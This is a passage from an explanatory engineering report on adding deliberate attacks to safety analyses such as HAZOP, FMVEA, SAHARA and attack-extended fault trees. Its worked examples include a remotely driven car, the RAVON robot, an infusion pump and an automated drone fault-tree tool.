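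| Assumptions | Commands come from the operator on duty, who wants to drive safely | Commands may come from someone else, or from an operator who wants to cause harm |

The function and the hazard, a moving car that cannot be made to brake, stay the same when the system definition includes hostile people. The team can now consider more causes of that hazard, such as a technician disabling the link monitor during a service.

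The interfaces can then be classified. Assume, for illustration, that the car accepts remote diagnostics and that no barriers separate its networks:

| Interface | Own class | Highest class from which an attacker could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnostic port | 3 | 7 |
| Network between the car's control units | 4 | 7 |
| Control centre's wired network | 4 | 7 |
| Phone pairing over Bluetooth | 5 | 7 |
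| Fixed line from the control centre | 6 | 7 |
| Mobile link, also used for updates | 7 | 7 |

Everything except the lens is now in class 7, so the classes no longer help the team decide where to look first. The table still shows how a barrier would change a row's class. For example, if the designers can prove that remote messages never reach the diagnostic functions, that row goes back to class 3.

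The system boundary is partly a legal question. Germany's remote-driving ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*. It defines the overall system as the car, its remote-driving equipment and the control station, which is everything outside the car that enables the person to drive it. Read literally, that could include the mobile network, which the definition doesn't name. Applicants must submit a functional safety concept for the overall system and an IT security concept, so a team could still consider different attackers and interfaces in each.

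Including the mobile network in the system definition doesn't give the car company control over it. Under the EU railway rules, a company that can't implement a safeguard itself may transfer the hazard to another company that agrees to manage it. A mobile network operator might well refuse, and then the car has to remain safe even when someone hostile controls the network.

### Practical objections

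The list has no natural end. Hänninen and colleagues concede that theirs is "not complete in any sense" and offer it only as guidance. Lisova and colleagues add that some risk always remains because nobody can identify every source of harm, and that companies have to balance safeguards against their cost. Neither point helps a team decide when to stop. The EU's railway rules let the team finish once no further "reasonably foreseeable" hazards need considering. This works fairly well for failures, which leave records, but the range of foreseeable attacks can change whenever a researcher publishes a new one.

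Listing interfaces is a better way to bound the system than listing people, because a design has a finite number of interfaces and a team can check its list against wiring diagrams and network scans. The team can then group people by the access they have. A competitor and a terrorist who both lack a login belong in the same group, whatever their motives, while a technician with a working password belongs in another. This method wouldn't catch a test connection that a supplier forgot to document, but it would spare the team from debating whether a particular kind of person, such as a journalist, might attack the brakes.

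Another objection is that safety engineers don't know enough about attacks to write such a definition. Hänninen and colleagues agree, and want the organisation's different teams to write it together. For the hazard workshop, Lisova and colleagues suggest either training the safety staff in security or bringing in people who already know it. Malm, Berger and colleagues, in *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*, also find that the two fields need to cooperate, especially when identifying and treating risks. This advice is sensible but doesn't cover who decides when the teams disagree. For example, a security engineer may want to close the diagnostic port that a safety engineer needs for inspections. The railway rules require the company proposing the change to find a solution when the parties can't.

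The extension also requires more work on products that a company thought it had finished analysing. Engineers often begin with the hazard list from a similar project, and the railway rules allow a team that uses an existing system as its reference to check only that the reference is relevant and identify the differences. But if the original analysis didn't consider attackers, the new one will have the same gap, even if the systems are identical. Hänninen and colleagues therefore require teams to reassess and reclassify reused hazards even when the product's function and context haven't changed. They don't suggest an order, which a manufacturer with thousands of old entries would need. It could start with hazards whose safeguards an attacker can reach over a wide-area network, since one attack there could affect the most systems.

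## How are attacks added to hazard tables and guideword reviews?

Once the system definition includes hostile people, the team has to add their possible actions to the tables it already uses. Researchers have extended HAZOP, FMEA and HARA for this purpose. This section compares the extended methods using one attack on the remotely driven car's fallback braking.

Suppose the link monitor triggers this braking when a "link alive" signal from the car's radio unit stops. During a service, a dishonest technician hides a device on the car's internal network. The device imitates the radio unit and keeps sending "link alive" after the link is lost.

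### HAZOP: the same guidewords, more causes

A HAZOP team applies its guidewords to the braking command that the monitor sends to the brakes. For the guideword "no", the row might look like this before and after the extension:

| Version | Deviation | Causes | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No braking command when the link drops | Timer fault, broken wire, monitor without power | Car rolls on with nobody driving | Self-test at start-up, backup power |
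| Extended | The same | Also a hidden device that fakes "link alive", or someone who switches the monitor off through the diagnostic port | The same, at a moment the attacker chooses | Also a check that the signal comes from the radio unit, and a diagnostic port that refuses commands while the car moves |

Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, describe this procedure and report using it on a self-driving research car. For the car, they kept a standard set of guidewords and added malicious acts to the possible causes. Their general description of the method also mentions extra guidewords for security. The standard guidewords cover a braking command well, because it can go wrong in a limited number of ways, whether the cause is an attack or an accident. Extra guidewords are useful for attacks that change no flow, such as copying an operator's password, which a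 team that asks only about "no", "more" and "late" could easily overlook.

Analysts using the old guidewords also find the opposite hazard, a braking command that comes when nothing is wrong. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an attacker triggers the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) give a fuller before-and-after comparison in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*. They studied the control system of a spillway gate, which releases water when a reservoir gets too full. They applied guidewords to the measured water level, the setpoint, the control command, the gate's position and the status reports. An ordinary HAZOP gave 18 deviations, all with accidental causes such as a fouled sensor or a typing error.

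Those causes leave out deliberate attacks. Frempong-Kore and colleagues describe one from April 2025, when pro-Russian hackers used a web page with a weak password to open the floodgates of a dam at Lake Risevatnet in Norway. About 7.2 million litres ran out over four hours, or 500 litres a second, before the operators noticed. The river was low and nobody was hurt. The closest row in the ordinary table is a setpoint lower than intended, which leads to excessive discharge and flooding downstream. Its causes are an operator's input error and a unit conversion mistake. One of its safeguards is operator training, which would not stop an attacker who has logged in as the operator.

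Frempong-Kore and colleagues then rewrote two of the 18 rows with attacks as causes. For a level reading that is too low, they list intercepted sensor messages, altered controller software and replayed old readings. They state that the same pattern holds for the whole table, with more targeted causes and a need for safeguards beyond redundancy. That is plausible, but they published only the two rewritten rows as evidence.

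### What the review team has to know

Few people in a HAZOP meeting know attacks as well as an experienced maintenance engineer knows the usual reasons a sensor reads low. The team therefore has to agree beforehand on how skilled the assumed attacker is, what they know about the design and which interfaces they can reach. For example, a team that assumes a trained technician will keep a hidden device on its list of possible causes, but would dismiss it as far-fetched if it assumed a bored teenager.

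Bloomfield and colleagues assumed sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone can buy a car once it is on sale, study it and practise on it. This reasoning applies less well to a one-off chemical plant, though former employees and contractors may know the plant just as thoroughly.

They also bring security specialists into the meeting, because judging a countermeasure takes both safety and security expertise. For the hidden device, a security specialist might suggest that the monitor accept only signals with a valid cryptographic code. A safety engineer would then ask what happens if a clock error makes genuine codes look invalid. The car would brake in traffic for no reason, so the team would have to add another row to the table.

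The meeting's results go out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the analysis periodically during operation and whenever someone updates a safety-related component or new information about threats appears.

### FMEA becomes FMVEA

*Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, 2014) extended FMEA to failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which gives each part of an FMEA row a counterpart for attacks. A vulnerability replaces the failure's cause, a threat mode (the way someone exploits the vulnerability) replaces the failure mode, and a threat agent (the attacker) replaces the random event that makes a part fail.

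To find threat modes, the analyst goes through STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat to computer systems. The definitions below follow a table by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the examples apply them to the remote car.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A hidden device imitates the radio unit |
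| Tampering | Modifying data or software without permission | Someone changes the monitor's time limit from half a second to an hour |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | A technician denies having changed the time limit, and no log exists |
| Information disclosure | Giving information to someone who has no right to it | An outsider watches the car's video |
| Denial of service | Exhausting what a service needs to run | Someone floods the network so that commands arrive too late |
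| Elevation of privilege | Doing something without the authority to do it | A phone paired for music sends a braking command |

STRIDE's categories prompt the team much as guidewords do. One threat can belong to several categories, and *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* notes that the categories do not cover specific attack methods. For example, "spoofing" prompts a team to ask who could imitate the radio unit, but somebody still has to know that a device on the internal network could do it.

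With the hidden device added, the FMVEA has two rows where the FMEA had one:

| Type | Mode | Cause or vulnerability | Who acts | Effect | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | No braking command | Timer fault in the monitor's software | Nobody | Car rolls on with nobody driving | 10 out of 10 | Occurrence 3 out of 10 |
| Threat | Spoofing of the radio unit | Monitor does not check who sent "link alive" | Dishonest technician | The same, if the link is down | Catastrophic | Attack rating 8 out of 12 |

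The attack rating is the sum of four scores, each from 1 to 3:

$$A = m + c + r + u$$

- $m$, motivation: 1 for a target of opportunity, 3 for the attacker's main target
- $c$, capabilities: the attacker's knowledge, money and other resources
- $r$, reachability: 1 for no network, 2 for a private network, 3 for a public one
- $u$, "unusualness": 1 for restricted technology, 2 for commercially available, 3 for standard

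The last name is confusing because the most ordinary technology gets the highest score. The idea is that attackers know less about unusual systems and have to work harder to find flaws in them.

Schmittner and colleagues give an insider 3 for motivation and 1 for capabilities. Adding 2 for a private network and 2 for commercially available parts brings the technician's attack to 8. The same attack by a hacker with 1 for motivation and 2 for capabilities would score 7.

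Because the scores are added, a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another. A determined and highly capable attacker facing an isolated plant with restricted technology scores $3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8$. The casual hacker facing a machine with a public mobile connection also scores $1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8$. The two situations call for very different safeguards. Engineers also dispute whether attacks can be rated this way.

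The 8 is also not comparable with the occurrence score of 3 in the row above. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated attack ratings against failure probabilities, because hardly any data exist. They cite an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro put decoy industrial systems on the internet and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days, but they advise taking such results "with a pinch of salt". A count of attacks on internet decoys is a poor guide to how often technicians hide devices in cars. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless describes a final step in FMVEA that multiplies severity by the failure or attack probability to get a risk number. Without calibration, analysts can use that number to rank threats against each other but not against failures.

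Schmittner and colleagues tested the method on a test stand for car engines, with measuring devices that a company could query over a mobile network. They found four effects of one threat mode, an attacker posing as a measuring device. In the most severe, the attacker intercepts a change of settings but confirms it to the operator. Different devices then work with different settings, and the stand, which can tilt a running engine, could destroy itself and the engine. This effect's row in the table has an attack rating of 8 for an insider.

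Another row covers false reports about a device's condition. Schmittner and colleagues rate its severity as marginal because a false report of wear causes only unnecessary maintenance. But they also write that an attacker could report a worn device as healthy, so that a defect goes unnoticed. That effect deserved its own row. This mistake also occurs in ordinary FMEAs, but it is more likely with attacks because an attacker can choose between several effects.

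### HARA becomes SAHARA

Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, combined the automotive HARA with STRIDE. The name stands for security-aware hazard and risk analysis. Chockalingam and colleagues set out its steps:

1. Carry out an ordinary HARA, with an ASIL, a safety goal and a safe state for each hazard.
2. Use STRIDE to model possible attacks on the system.
3. Rate each threat by the resources it requires, the know-how it requires and its criticality, meaning how grave its consequences are.
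4. Derive a security level from the three ratings.
5. Pass every threat with a criticality above 2 to the safety analysis, since it may violate a safety goal.

Macher and colleagues intend the classification to determine how many countermeasures a threat calls for. A grave threat that needs only cheap equipment and little knowledge therefore deserves the most attention. For the remote car, with invented criticality ratings, the HARA row and two SAHARA rows might look like this:

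| Analysis | Event or threat | Ratings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARA | Car does not brake for a pedestrian on a busy town street | S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D; the car must brake when the link drops |
| SAHARA | Spoofing: a hidden device fakes "link alive" | Resources: cheap electronics. Know-how: the car's internal messages. Criticality: 3 | Goes to the safety analysis |
| SAHARA | Information disclosure: an outsider watches the car's video | Resources: a laptop. Know-how: the video system. Criticality: 1 | Stays with the security team |

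The threshold spares the safety team from reading about every minor attack, such as the theft of an address book, but it relies heavily on one rating. Someone with a jammer could use the video to see exactly when a person steps into the road. Yet unauthorized access to the video may seem to deserve a low criticality rating, because an outsider cannot steer the car by watching it.

The safety analysis then has to address the threats it receives, and its existing HARA ratings may no longer fit. In an example with an electronic accelerator, Lisova and colleagues rate unintended acceleration on a motorway as S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The controllability rating (C1) is good because the driver can brake, slow the car through the clutch or turn off the engine. They find controllability hard to assess for an attack, because the attacker might also tamper with these means of regaining control.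 If the driver lost all of them, C1 would become C3 and the event would need ASIL D.

SAHARA, Macher and colleagues' approach, was first tried on a battery management system, the electronics that supervise an electric or hybrid car's battery. Chockalingam and colleagues found no other application of SAHARA in their survey, but they found four of FMVEA: the engine test stand, a car's communication unit, a system for wireless software updates and a train control system. According to *strideSEA* (2025), other researchers later extended SAHARA with DREAD, a scoring method from computer security, to rank threats by risk.

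After ranking threats, a company still has to decide which ones it can tolerate. Chockalingam and colleagues compared seven combined safety and security methods and found that only one, developed for a nuclear power plant, covered that decision. FMVEA and SAHARA leave it to the user.

### Which of these do companies use?

Of the three, HAZOP has the clearest signs of commercial use in its extended form. Frempong-Kore and colleagues write that "cyber HAZOP" has become more popular in the process industries, where an industry technical report gives guidance on considering attacks alongside ordinary process hazards. Risktec, the consultancy behind *CyHAZOP*, sells such reviews, partly on the argument that managers and engineers already know the method. Ansys' *HAZOP and Guideword Analysis*, from the manual of a commercial safety tool, tells users they can apply guidewords to find failures, limitations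 or vulnerabilities. These are sellers' descriptions, so they show that the method is available to buy but don't show how many companies buy it.

There is less evidence that FMVEA and SAHARA are in use. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, covers 15 methods, including FMEA, HAZOP and HARA but not FMVEA or SAHARA. It also includes threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the car industry's security counterpart to HARA. Companies may still use methods that the guide leaves out. Parts of the two methods also appear elsewhere. Eclipse S-CORE's *Security Analysis Threat Models*, a guideline from an open-source car software project, lists "threat modes" by STRIDE category, the same combination that FMVEA uses.

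Car makers more often keep HARA and TARA separate and exchange results between them. Fockel, Schubert and colleagues (2022) complained in *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems* that companies ran the two kinds of analysis in "separate silos". *Technical Report* (2022), on automating threat analysis for vehicles, describes a proposal by Bosch engineers to derive the inputs of a TARA from the results of a HARA. In *When cyber threats become safety failures* (2026), the engineering company Hitex links the two through shared interfaces for a battery management system. Each team can then keep the procedure its own standard expects, but this works only if somebody checks that a threat in one table is linked to the matching hazard in the other.

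### Attacks that need more than one row

FMVEA, like FMEA, analyzes one cause at a time. The technician's hidden device does no harm while the link works, because the operator can still brake. If an attacker only jams the link, the monitor stops the car. An attacker who uses the device and jams the link leaves the car moving with nobody driving. The FMVEA row records the jamming only as a condition, "if the link is down", as though the link would drop by chance.

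Schmittner and colleagues concede that their method can overlook attacks with several stages. In one row of their table, an attacker intercepts login details for a measuring device, and they rate the severity as insignificant. That rating is correct for the theft alone, but they explain that the stolen login could be the first step towards further attacks. SAHARA's threshold could exclude the same theft before the safety team saw it.

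STRIDE does not fix this problem, because analysts usually apply it to one system element at a time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a trial on a test system for power-grid measurements. STRIDE worked well there for individual components, with the caveat that it can miss threats that arise only from interactions between them.

HAZOP tables also give each deviation its own row, but a team can consider several rows together. Frempong-Kore and colleagues combined their two rewritten deviations into one attack, in which the attacker feeds the gate's controller a false low water level and suppresses the alarms at the same time. The controller keeps the gate shut, the operator sees nothing unusual and the reservoir rises. The ordinary table already listed both deviations. It also listed redundant level sensors as a safeguard, but one attack can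 falsify both sensors' readings if they are sent over the same part of the network.

Checking every combination becomes impractical as the table grows. Eighteen deviations form $18 \times 17 / 2 = 153$ pairs, which a team could check in a few days. A table with 200 rows has 19,900 pairs, not counting attacks with three steps. A team can shorten the work by grouping rows according to the access they require and examining only combinations within a group, such as everything a technician with a diagnostic tool could do. Common cause analysis, another method in the VDA guide, helps in a similar way and includes cybersecurity among the effects to assess. Schmittner and colleagues suggest supporting FMVEA with fault trees that include attacks, because an AND gate can represent steps that are dangerous only together.

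## How are attacks added to a fault tree?

The fault tree for the remotely driven car has three basic causes: failing brakes ($B$), a dropped link ($L$) and a monitor that misses the drop ($M$). To add attacks, the analyst asks which of these someone could also bring about on purpose. A jammer ($J$) has the same effect as a dropped link. The technician's hidden device ($D$) has the same effect as a monitor that does not react. Each attack goes next to the failure it resembles, under a new OR gate. Leaving aside attacks on the brakes, the tree becomes

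$$T = B \lor \big((L \lor J) \land (M \lor D)\big)$$

The minimal cut sets are now $\{B\}$, $\{L, M\}$, $\{L, D\}$, $\{J, M\}$ and $\{J, D\}$. The ordinary tree had only the first two. $\{J, D\}$ contains both steps of the attack that would not fit into a single FMVEA row. Neither step is a failure, so a more reliable radio and monitor would not prevent the attack.

### Steiner's method

Steiner (2016), in *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, turned this idea into a procedure and tried it on four systems. It uses component fault trees, in which each part of the system has its own small tree with inputs and outputs. The steps are:

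1. Choose the unwanted event with the help of an FMEA or a HAZOP.
2. Build an ordinary fault tree for it.
3. Search the tree from the top down for events that an attack could also cause, and add each attack through an OR gate.
4. Recompute the minimal cut sets and sort them into failure-only, mixed and attack-only.

For the third step, Steiner suggests STRIDE or FMVEA as prompts and pays most attention to interfaces and communication channels, which attackers can reach most easily. In the final version of the method, the attacks are in a separate "attacker" component. When someone discovers a new attack, the analyst changes that component and adds an input wherever the attack reaches the system.

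Other researchers had joined a fault tree drawn by the safety team to an attack tree drawn by the security team wherever both contained the same event. An attack tree is the same kind of diagram with an attacker's goal at the top. Steiner decided against joining separate trees because the teams may use different names for the same event, and because an attacker's goal, such as gaining access, is often not a failure, so someone has to go through both trees by hand. But Steiner concedes that two full analyses might miss fewer causes. An analyst who starts from failures can easily overlook an attack that resembles none of them.

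How a set is sorted in the fourth step affects what the designer can do about it. A mixed set needs a failure as well as an attack, so more reliable parts make it less probable. An attack-only set depends entirely on the attacker, so Steiner recommends adding a safeguard that would also have to fail, which makes the set mixed. This works only if the attacker cannot disable the safeguard. If the attacker can, the analyst has to add that attack to the tree alongside the safeguard's failure, which produces an attack-only set with one more step.

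### A robot with three ways to stop

RAVON was an off-road research robot at the University of Kaiserslautern. It weighed 750 kg and drove at up to 10 km/h. It used cameras and laser scanners to avoid obstacles, and if these sensors missed one, an electrical safety chain was the last resort. Three mechanisms could interrupt the chain and stop the motors: a button on the robot, a wireless button carried by an operator, and pressure-sensitive edges on the bumpers.

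Steiner's unwanted event is that RAVON does not stop in front of an obstacle. This can happen in two ways. Either the motor controllers do not carry out the stop, for which any one of six causes is enough, or all three stop mechanisms fail to interrupt the chain. These are the causes, with a probability for each failure and a likelihood for each attack:

| Part | Failures | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
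| Motor controllers | Wrong brake settings ($10^{-5}$), short circuit at an input ($10^{-5}$), software fault ($10^{-7}$) | Brake settings changed (low), input bypassed (low), software manipulated (low) |
| Button on the robot | Out of reach ($10^{-5}$), not working ($10^{-7}$) | Bypassed (low), covered or jammed in place (low) |
| Wireless button | Sender's battery empty ($10^{-5}$), sender not working ($10^{-7}$), receiver not working ($10^{-7}$) | Signal jammed (high), sender sabotaged (medium), receiver bypassed (low) |
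| Bumpers | Edge not pressed ($10^{-5}$), edge not working ($10^{-7}$), relay not working ($10^{-7}$) | Edge bypassed (medium), relay bypassed (low) |

The figure of $10^{-7}$ comes from the specifications of emergency stop buttons, and Steiner estimated the others from it. The likelihoods reflect how much access an attacker needs. Jamming works from a distance, while bypassing a relay requires handling the robot.

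A cut set for the stop mechanisms takes one cause from each of the last three rows. The rows have 4, 6 and 5 causes, so there are $4 \times 6 \times 5 = 120$ combinations. The same multiplication gives the split:

| Type | Combinations of three | Single causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-only | $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$ | 3 | 21 |
| Attack-only | $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ | 3 | 15 |
| Mixed | $120 - 18 - 12 = 90$ | 0 | 90 |
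| All | 120 | 6 | 126 |

A failure-only analysis would have found 21 cut sets, and adding attacks raised the total to 126. The analyst learned less than this increase suggests, because all 105 additional sets come from ten attacks entered next to eleven failures. The attacks did not change the shape of the tree, and the motor controllers were already a weak point where one failure was enough to cause the top event.

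The extended tree shows that better controllers would not fully solve the problem, because someone with access to them could still change the brake settings. Steiner rates this as unlikely and would add a safeguard only if avoiding single causes were an absolute requirement. The rating holds only while an attacker needs physical access, so it would need revision if a later version of the robot accepted brake settings over the radio.

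### A rating in two parts

Steiner gives failures probabilities but considers attack probabilities too hard to obtain, so attacks get a level: low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Each cut set then has a rating with two parts, $(P, L)$. The probabilities of its failures multiply, and the likelihood is that of its least likely attack:

$$P = P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \qquad L = \min(L_1, L_2, \dots)$$

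The minimum makes sense because the attacker has to complete every step, and the hardest one holds up the rest.

Two of RAVON's mixed sets show how this works. In both, the button is out of reach and someone jams the wireless signal. They differ only at the bumpers:

- In set X, nothing presses the edge, which is a failure. The rating is $(10^{-5} \times 10^{-5}, \text{high}) = (10^{-10}, \text{high})$.
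- In set Y, someone has bypassed the edge, which is an attack of medium likelihood. The rating is $(10^{-5}, \text{medium})$.

Y has the higher probability, but X has the higher attack likelihood. An analyst can't tell which is worse without knowing whether the step from medium to high attack likelihood outweighs a factor of 100,000 in probability, and the method doesn't define how to weigh one against the other. Two mixed sets can be ranked only if one of them is at least as high in both parts. For other pairs, Steiner leaves the analyst to decide which part takes priority. A failure-only set and an attack-only set have no part in common, so they go in separate lists.

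The likelihoods also depend on the choice of rule. Taking the minimum gives an attack with three medium steps the same rating as an attack with one. Steiner offers an alternative that treats each level as a fraction of the highest, multiplies the fractions, scales the product back to the original range and rounds up. Three medium steps then come to $(2/3)^3 \times 3 \approx 0.9$, which rounds up to 1, or low.

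The difference is larger when several separate attacks could each cause the unwanted event. If an attacker picks the most promising one, the overall likelihood is the maximum, so three low attacks remain low. If several attackers might try at once, Steiner uses the formula for an OR gate:

$$\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3\right) \times 3 \approx 2.1$$

This rounds up to 3, so the same three attacks now rate as high. Steiner acknowledges that the formula tends to overestimate on such a short scale and suggests also calculating the maximum. Even with a better formula, the input levels might not mean anything.

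### Where the higher failure probability comes from

For RAVON's unwanted event as a whole, Steiner reports a rating of $(1.8 \times 10^{-4}, \text{high})$. The failure-only sets account for little of that probability. The three single failures add up to

$$10^{-5} + 10^{-5} + 10^{-7} \approx 0.00002$$

and the 18 combinations of three failures together add only about $10^{-15}$. Nearly all the rest comes from mixed sets with one failure and two attacks. An attack has no probability, so Steiner leaves it out of the multiplication, which has the same effect as treating it as certain. The set's probability is then simply that of its one failure.

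The two failures of the button on the robot add up to $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$. Each can combine with three attacks on the wireless button and two on the bumpers, so they count six times. By the same reasoning, the wireless button's failures count four times and the bumpers' failures six times:

$$6(1.01 \times 10^{-5}) + 4(1.02 \times 10^{-5}) + 6(1.02 \times 10^{-5}) \approx 0.00016$$

Adding the single failures gives 0.00018, nine times the failure-only figure, although no part of the robot has become less reliable.

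The sum of 0.00018 is not the probability that RAVON hits something. If the attacks were certain, the attack-only sets would occur too, and the robot would never stop. The sum also counts one failure several times, because a button that is out of reach is a single event but appears in six of these sets. Counting each failure once gives about 0.00005. Steiner notes that adding up cut sets gives only an upper limit and describes an exact method for ordinary probabilities. For a designer, it would be clearer to state 0.00002 as the figure without attacks and list the 15 attack-only sets next to it.

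For a single mixed set, treating the attack as certain is more useful because it gives an upper limit. The harm cannot happen more often than the failure it requires, as long as the attacker cannot also cause that failure, for instance by leaving the wireless sender on until its battery is empty.

### Cruise control, a tractor and an infusion pump

Steiner's other three systems gave very different proportions:

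| System | Cut sets | Failure-only | Mixed | Attack-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVON | 126 | 21 | 90 | 15 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 124 | 28 | 54 | 42 |
| Remotely controlled tractor | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Infusion pump | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind another, and the unwanted event is a crash into the car in front. Any one of 14 causes can produce the crash on its own, and 12 of them are attacks. Ten of the attacks involve tampering with components inside the car, and Steiner rates them low. The other two falsify the speed that the car in front reports by radio, and one of them has a high rating. The following car has no second source for that speed, so an accidental error in it, with a probability of 0.015, can also cause the crash on its own. The car measures the distance itself as well as receiving it by radio, so it takes two causes to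 get the distance wrong. A designer could give the car a second source for the speed, which would help against both errors and attacks.

The 42 attack-only sets are a less useful result. The car has four wheel-speed sensors, and two wrong readings are enough to mislead it. The analysis lists two attacks on each sensor, which gives four combinations for each of the six pairs of sensors, or 24 of the 42 sets. If Steiner had listed three attacks on each sensor, the same pairs would have produced 54 sets instead of 24. The number of cut sets depends partly on how finely an analyst divides the causes, so it is a poor measure of how exposed a system is.

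In the third example, a tractor leaves its planned path and hits something or someone. All 13 single causes are failures. In each of the three mixed sets, an attacker takes over the remote control and sets too much throttle, too little braking or a wrong steering angle. The "failure" in these sets is that the remote control is switched on, which has a probability of 0.04 but is normal use. Whenever someone drives the tractor remotely, an attack can cause the accident without any failure, so the label "mixed" could falsely reassure a designer.

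Steiner's overall probability of 0.11 for the tractor is too high. It is roughly what results from combining three sets, each with a probability of 0.04, as if they were independent, but all three require the same remote control to be on. The remote control is on only 4% of the time, and the failure-only sets contribute about one in a million, so the overall probability cannot be much above 0.04.

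The infusion pump gives a patient painkillers, and its unwanted event is a wrong dose without an alarm. Steiner took a generic pump model from the University of Pennsylvania and added a weakness reported in a real pump in 2015, which let anyone who plugged into its network port log in with full control and no password. Only one failure-only set contains a single failure, the pump's control unit setting wrong values, which has a probability of $10^{-7}$. The others need two failures and have probabilities of $10^{-13}$ or less. The one attack-only set consists of reaching the port and logging in, both rated high. The attacker can then change the dose and switch off the alarm.

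The pump example shows the clearest gain of the four. Each of RAVON's attacks defeats one mechanism that a failure already in the tree could also defeat. The attack on the pump reaches both sides of the AND gate, so the alarm no longer provides independent protection. The size of a cut set is also a weak guide for attacks. Two failures in one set are normally a rare coincidence, but here the two entries are consecutive steps by the same person.

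### Order, cost and countermeasures

An ordinary AND gate ignores the order of events, but the order matters for the remote car. If someone jams the link before the technician has installed the hidden device, the monitor stops the car and the attack fails. Attack-fault trees, which Kumar and Stoelinga introduced in 2017, can represent this order. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Stoelinga co-wrote, describes a gate whose inputs have to occur in sequence, and others for spare parts and for events that automatically trigger further events.

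Attack-fault trees also describe the attacker in more detail than Steiner's three levels of low, medium and high. An analyst can give each step of an attack a cost, a duration and a required skill. Software then simulates the tree many times to calculate, for example, how the chance of a successful attack rises with the attacker's budget. That would help a company that wants to withstand a disgruntled employee but accepts that it cannot withstand a foreign intelligence service. This method needs far more input than Steiner's, because someone has to supply figures for every step. Published applications include an oil pipeline. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) describes a later extension that adds countermeasures to the same diagram.

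Kolb and colleagues compared 14 ways of modelling safety and security together, including an earlier version of Steiner's method. They note that engineers can keep their existing software if they treat attacks as ordinary basic causes, but object that this does not help with conflicts between safety and security. Their standard example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. They conclude that the interaction between safety and security is "still ill-understood", and that none of the 14 methods introduced new elements to represent it.

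### Generating the attacks automatically

A fault tree drawn by hand goes out of date when someone publishes a new vulnerability. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) present SAFT-GT, a set of programs that updates the attacks in the tree while the system is running. They tested it on a laboratory drone that takes its flight path from a control computer.

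A safety expert first draws a fault tree for an event such as "drone crashes into a person" and marks the places where an attack could enter. The programs then do the following:

1. They list the software running on the system, the data it exchanges and the libraries it uses.
2. They look these up in public databases of known vulnerabilities.
3. They turn each match into a small attack tree and attach it wherever the attack would have the marked effect.
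4. They calculate the average time until the unwanted event and pass it to the software that decides whether to reconfigure the drone.

For example, the drone used version 2.1.1 of a messaging library called Fast DDS. Versions before 2.4.0 have a known flaw that lets an attacker flood a device with traffic. SAFT-GT attaches this flaw below the event "messages get lost". Once someone installs a corrected version, the flaw no longer matches the installed version, so it no longer appears in the tree.

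A complete run took about 15 minutes, most of it spent listing the libraries and searching for vulnerabilities. The programs found 77 vulnerabilities, and the fault tree for injury to a person grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. Some of that growth comes from false matches, because Pekaric and colleagues kept a loose text search so they could test large trees. But even a tree half that size would be too large to keep up to date by hand.

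The calculated times are much less convincing. Unlike Steiner, Pekaric and colleagues give attacks and failures the same kind of number. They take a published score $e$ for the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability, assume that it applies to a period of 30 days, and convert it into a rate:

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1 - e)}{30 \text{ days}}$$

A score of 10% then gives an average of 285 days until an attack succeeds. But elsewhere the paper defines the score as the probability of exploitation within 12 months of disclosure, which would make the average about nine and a half years.

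The failures in the paper's example have a similar problem. A damaged rotor has a probability of 0.7 in the hand-drawn tree but a rate of 0.7 in the version used for the calculation. If that rate is per second, like the attack rates, the rotor lasts 1.4 seconds on average, and no vulnerability could noticeably change the result. Pekaric and colleagues sensibly advise using the times only to compare configurations of the same system, but even a comparison requires failures and attacks to be in the same units.

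Seven researchers with experience in safety modelling also saw a presentation of SAFT-GT. Six called the approach relevant or very relevant, but only one called it applicable and the other six were neutral. None had used it. Some pointed out that many successful attacks never reach a public database, and that a physical attack, such as disturbing a memory chip with a magnetic field, would not appear in a model of data flows. An analyst can add such attacks by hand, but only if they know about them.

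### The unwanted event stays the same

Someone chooses the event at the top of the tree before an analyst or a program adds attacks. Adding attacks can therefore reveal new causes of that event but not other events to analyze. SAFT-GT's 1,845 nodes all concern a drone hitting a person, because a safety expert chose that as the top event.

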